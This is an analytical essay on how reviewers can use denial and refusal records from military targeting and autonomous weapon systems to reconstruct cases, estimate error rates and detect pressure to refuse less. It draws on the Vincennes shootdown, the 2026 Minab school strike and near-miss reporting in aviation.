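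A memo signed by US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 28 September 2026 requires a signed explanation for every rejected request under its approval process for counter-drone systems. The explanation goes to a joint task force, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo aims to get equipment to troops faster and does not change the rules on its operational use, so it does not cover decisions to hold fire. It does, however, give people outside the refusing office a record of who rejected each request and why.

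## What reviewers can learn from denial records

Reviewers can use denial records to find out who did what in a single case, to estimate how often a system refuses wrongly, and to spot pressure on it to refuse less. One complete record may be enough to explain a case. Estimating an error rate requires a random sample and some way of learning what the targets were, and pressure usually becomes visible only over weeks or months.

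### The Vincennes tapes

No detailed public investigation of a refused strike appears to exist, so the best example of how to reconstruct a single case comes from a strike that went ahead. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all of the roughly 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an F-14 fighter diving towards the ship. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares the crew's testimony with data tapes from the ship's combat system. A naval laboratory received the tapes by hand under a documented chain of custody.

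The tapes gave the aircraft's position and altitude second by second, its transponder signals and every button the console operators pressed. They showed an ordinary commercial flight that stayed inside its air corridor, transmitted a civilian code and climbed until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet. Yet in the last minute a crew member kept calling out that the aircraft was losing altitude and speeding up. The officer who advised the captain on air defence passed this on without looking at the display in front of him, which showed the altitude rising.

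The recording also showed that the government's public account was wrong. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had initially described an aircraft diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal corridor. The Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports the investigation's finding that the aircraft was climbing inside the corridor at 400 to 475 miles an hour. Without the recording, the false account would have been hard to disprove, because three other crew members supported the report of a descent.

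The ship had briefly picked up a transponder code that it associated with Iranian F-14s, although the airliner was not sending it. The signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground at the airport, but the investigators could not verify this. They also could not tell from the tapes why anyone saw a descent. A medical team suggested stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which the mind rejects data that do not fit what it expects.

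The senior officers who reviewed the investigation also disagreed about how much the false report mattered. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought it "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that this one item would have settled the decision. The tapes could show what was on the captain's displays but not how he weighed what people told him.

When the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away, the air-defence officer asked to engage it, and the captain held off because the ship had detected no matching electronic emissions. He fired two or three minutes later. Although the first decision was a hold rather than a refusal, it belongs in the audit trail because a reviewer should ask what changed in between. The aircraft had come closer and the captain had less time, but he had also been told, wrongly, that it was descending. A record that put each reported altitude beside the measured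 one would have exposed the error quickly. A denial record should likewise pair reported and measured values whenever a person's report leads to an override.

### Estimating an error rate

Suppose reviewers draw 200 refusals at random and judge 30 of them mistaken. The estimated error rate is 15 per cent. A standard method, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true rates that fit this result:

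(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.15, n = 200 and z = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, the range is about 11 to 21 per cent. The calculation assumes that the 200 refusals were drawn at random. Refusals that operators had complained about would probably have a much higher error rate than refusals in general.

Reviewers have to agree beforehand on what counts as a mistaken denial. Suppose the software refuses a strike because it counts four civilians beside a truck, which is over the limit. If the civilians were statues, the software applied the right rule to a false count. If they were real but the commander would have waived the limit, the software worked and the limit may be too strict. Treating both as the same kind of mistake would send engineers looking for a fault in the wrong place.

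A larger difficulty is that reviewers may never learn what the refused target was. Analysts normally assess the damage after a strike, but after a refusal the drone flies on and nobody inspects the target. Banks have a similar problem because they don't find out whether rejected applicants would have repaid, though they can lend to a few of them as an experiment. An army cannot test its refusals by firing at the refused targets.

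An autonomous weapon system can keep watching some of the targets it refuses to strike. If it randomly picked one in 20 of these targets to observe for another half hour, reviewers would often see whether the apparent civilians moved or whether somebody uncovered a launcher. This uses flying time and means more surveillance of people who may have nothing to do with the war. Studying overridden refusals takes fewer resources, because the strike produces evidence, but operators tend to override the refusals they already believe are wrong, so an error rate based on those cases would probably overstate how often refusals are mistaken.

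Suppose 40 of the 200 sampled cases remain unclear, and reviewers find 24 mistakes among the other 160. The error rate among the cases they could judge is still 15 per cent. But the rate for the whole sample could be from 12 per cent, if every unclear refusal was correct, to 32 per cent, if every one was mistaken. A bigger sample would not narrow that range if the same share stayed unclear.

Reviewers make mistakes too. If they recognise 90 per cent of mistaken refusals but also condemn 10 per cent of correct ones, an observed rate of 15 per cent implies a true rate of only

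(0.15 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10) = 6 per cent.

More than half of the "mistakes" would then be errors by the reviewers. Reviewers are likely to make such errors when judging what would have happened otherwise. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how people can halt AI systems, draws on a database of 1,480 incidents in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. Two AI models coded the incidents that passed an initial screen. They agreed on what kind of stop had occurred in about 80 per cent of cases, but agreed on whether a stop would have been feasible in only about 60 per cent. Military reviewers with video and orders might do better, but they should measure their agreement, as with reason codes, before anyone relies on the 15 per cent.

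Even if reviewers knew exactly what share of refusals were mistaken, they could not tell from that how many approvals were mistaken. Two systems could each refuse 2,000 requests, 15 per cent of them mistakenly, and still differ in how many requests they wrongly approve.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct refusals | 1,700 | 1,700 |
| Mistaken refusals | 300 | 300 |
| Requests wrongly approved | 20 | 1,700 |
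| Share of bad requests stopped | 99 per cent | 50 per cent |

A reviewer who had only the denial records could not tell the two systems apart.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The fullest account of the Pentagon's investigation comes from officials who described it to the newspaper anonymously.

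The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the targeting data still listed it as a military site. Satellite images show that walls had separated it from the base by 2017. One analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database used for targeting. Planners entered the site into Maven with other potential targets, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day.

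The official findings appear to have remained unpublished as of early December. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) reported in March that a general from outside Central Command would lead the investigation. In October, Hegseth's advisers told staff that the findings would stay closed until after 3 November at the earliest, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this "went beyond negligence".

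Whether AI contributed is still in dispute. The officials told the Los Angeles Times that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence, though it is unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. These accounts could both be true if the software worked as designed but its users counted on a check it did not perform.

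No public account mentions a refusal, abstention or escalation concerning the school. If there was none, even perfect denial records from that day would contain nothing about its worst error. Reviewers would have to examine approvals as well, and a random sample of those would probably miss it. A sample of 200 from the roughly 13,000 targets struck with Maven's help would have had a 1.5 per cent chance of including the school. Even if reviewers found no mistakes in the sample, the true error rate could be as high as 1.5 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, or about 190 wrongly approved targets.

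Reviewers therefore need to supplement a random sample of approvals with a targeted search, for example for every approved site whose military status nobody had confirmed for several years, or whose entries in two databases conflict. RTÉ's *'Tech bros are going to war'* (2026) reports that supporters of military AI argue it improves accountability because the data can be recorded and audited. In Minab, somebody had recorded a vital piece of information, but in a place where the people choosing targets would not see it.

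Strikes do not always get a full follow-up. CNN reported in July that the Pentagon had delayed an intelligence review of the Minab strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026), a summary of the same report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, adds that two phases of damage assessment had confirmed American responsibility but nobody had authorised the third.

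Since the strike, Palantir has added a function to Maven that re-examines intelligence for anything that would disqualify a target, a person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times. It has reportedly caught some anomalies already, but reviewers could learn little about its quality from the number caught unless they also knew how many false alarms it raised and how many bad targets it missed.

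### Signs of pressure

Pressure on a system to refuse less often can appear as repeated requests to use force against one target, frequent overrides or looser limits. All three can have innocent causes, so reviewers should treat them as reasons to examine particular cases rather than as proof of misconduct.

Repeated requests are the easiest to check, provided the system links them. Override rates are easy to misread when the numbers are small. Suppose operators in a force override 10 per cent of refusals on average, and one of them overrides 6 of her 20. If she were no different from the others, she would have about a 1 per cent chance of reaching six or more. But if the force has 50 operators with 20 refusals each, there is a 43 per cent chance that at least one of them will reach six or more by luck alone. Her cases are worth reviewing, but the count alone does not justify disciplining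 her.

A looser limit is harder to notice because it makes the statistics look better. Suppose a limit of two civilians leads to 100 refusals in 1,000 requests. The commander then raises the limit to five, and the next 1,000 requests produce only 40 refusals. An inspector might conclude that operators were choosing targets more carefully. The software can test this by applying the old limit to the new requests without acting on the result. If the old limit would have stopped 110 of them, the choice of targets has not improved, and 70 requests passed this test only because the limit changed. This comparison requires logging the civilian estimate for approved requests as well as refused ones.

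Pressure can also leave fewer people in a position to object. According to the officials who described the Minab investigation, an order for an overwhelming assault, with more than 1,000 targets hit in the first 24 hours, shortened the time for finalising targets. The Pentagon had also cut its civilian-protection teams by roughly 90 per cent, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. No member of that team reviewed the school site, and it is unclear whether a review would have caught the error. Such cuts might look like an improvement in a log, because fewer staff would probably issue fewer vetoes. Reviewers of these records should therefore compare the number of vetoes with the number of people available to make them and, where possible, with the time each check took.

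### Misidentification in past wars

Studies of earlier wars give some support for logging the evidence behind an identification. CNA (2018) found that misidentification caused about half of all civilian casualties inflicted by US forces in Afghanistan. In one 2011 case, soldiers who had come under attack every day for a week mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for men with a weapon, and killed one girl and wounded four.

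A warning can also be lost before it reaches the people deciding on a strike. In Uruzgan in February 2010, analysts watching a drone's video told its crew that there were children in a group of vehicles. The crew did not pass this on to the ground force, which had to make that decision, and the attack caused 23 civilian casualties. A record of each message and its recipients, not just of the final decision, would show where the warning stopped.

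One machine's records may also not show that another machine classified the same target differently. In Iraq in 2003, an early-warning aircraft reported two US Navy jets as friendly, but a Patriot air-defence system classified one of them as a ballistic missile. The operator switched the launchers to automatic fire without checking the available tracking information, and the jet's pilot died. The Patriot's own log might show a correct response to a missile, so a reviewer would need the early-warning aircraft's data to see the mistake.

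CNA's finding counts casualties and leaves out correct identifications and attacks that somebody stopped, so it does not show that half of all identifications were wrong. It also does not test the effect of logging. CNA credits the later fall in casualties in Afghanistan to changes such as better planning, training and study of normal civilian behaviour. Its closest evidence on logging comes from Iraq in 2005, when US forces began tracking shootings at checkpoints and around convoys. Civilian casualties continued at a lower level, but US forces introduced new guidance and tactics at the same time, so nobody can tell how much the tracking contributed.

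### Near misses and punishment

Civil aviation has the longest experience of learning from events in which nobody was hurt. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American pilots and air traffic controllers. NASA removes names from the reports. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can generally avoid a penalty, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

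There is fairly good evidence that such protection leads to more reports. Denmark introduced confidential, non-punitive reporting by law in 2001, and its air traffic control provider counted more than 900 reports in the first year, compared with about 15 the year before. These figures come from one organisation, without a comparison group, but such a large jump is hard to attribute to chance. They measure willingness to report, not safety. Flying has become much safer over the decades in which these reporting systems spread, but aircraft, training and collision warnings also improved, and no controlled trial appears to have isolated the effect of reporting.

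The U.S. Department of Defense investigation describes a near miss on 8 June 1988, less than four weeks before the Vincennes fired. Another American warship in the Gulf ordered a British Airways flight to turn, and the turn brought it dangerously close to a second airliner. Dubai's controllers protested and the American embassy apologised. On 28 June the naval command sent its ships commercial flight schedules for the first time, including a Sunday departure for Flight 655, though the investigation does not link this to the near miss. The airliner took off on Sunday 3 July, 27 minutes late, and the Vincennes still treated it as hostile. Recording the near miss and circulating the schedules were not enough to prevent the attack.

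Denial records are more like flight-recorder data than pilots' voluntary reports. Many airlines analyse this data from routine flights, with the crews' identities protected, so they do not depend on pilots to report their own mistakes. A weapon can likewise log a refusal automatically. But the log will not show why an operator distrusted the refusal, so reviewers still need the operator to explain.

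Confidentiality is difficult in a military unit. Removing the operator's name from a report does little to hide their identity if only one person was on duty, and the commander who reads it may also decide on that person's promotion. A commander also cannot promise to overlook a possible war crime, because the law requires superiors to act on breaches. An override that kills civilians may require a criminal investigation, whatever anyone has promised the operator.

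US military crash investigations offer a workable precedent for less serious cases, such as a wrongly accepted refusal or an honest error that somebody caught in time. After an aircraft crash, the US armed forces can hold a safety investigation that takes statements under a promise of confidentiality, while a separate legal investigation collects its own evidence. A similar arrangement for refusals could leave the automatic record open to criminal investigators and protect only what the operator tells a safety office outside the chain of command.

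Publicity can undo even a mild, private correction. After the Vincennes investigation, General Crist issued the air-defense officer a non-punitive letter of censure. Crowe argued that the letter could hardly serve as a private lesson with so much public attention, and the defense secretary had it withdrawn.

Separating facts from blame does not guarantee trust either. The Army investigated an Iranian drone attack that killed six American soldiers in Kuwait in March 2026. It looked for facts and circumstances, not wrongdoing, and recommended no disciplinary action, according to the Associated Press article *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses*. Major Stephen Ramsbottom, who was wounded in the attack, called for an outside investigation because the military "investigating itself just isn't really working". A safety office for refusals would face the same suspicion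 if it belonged to the command whose limits and operators it reviewed.
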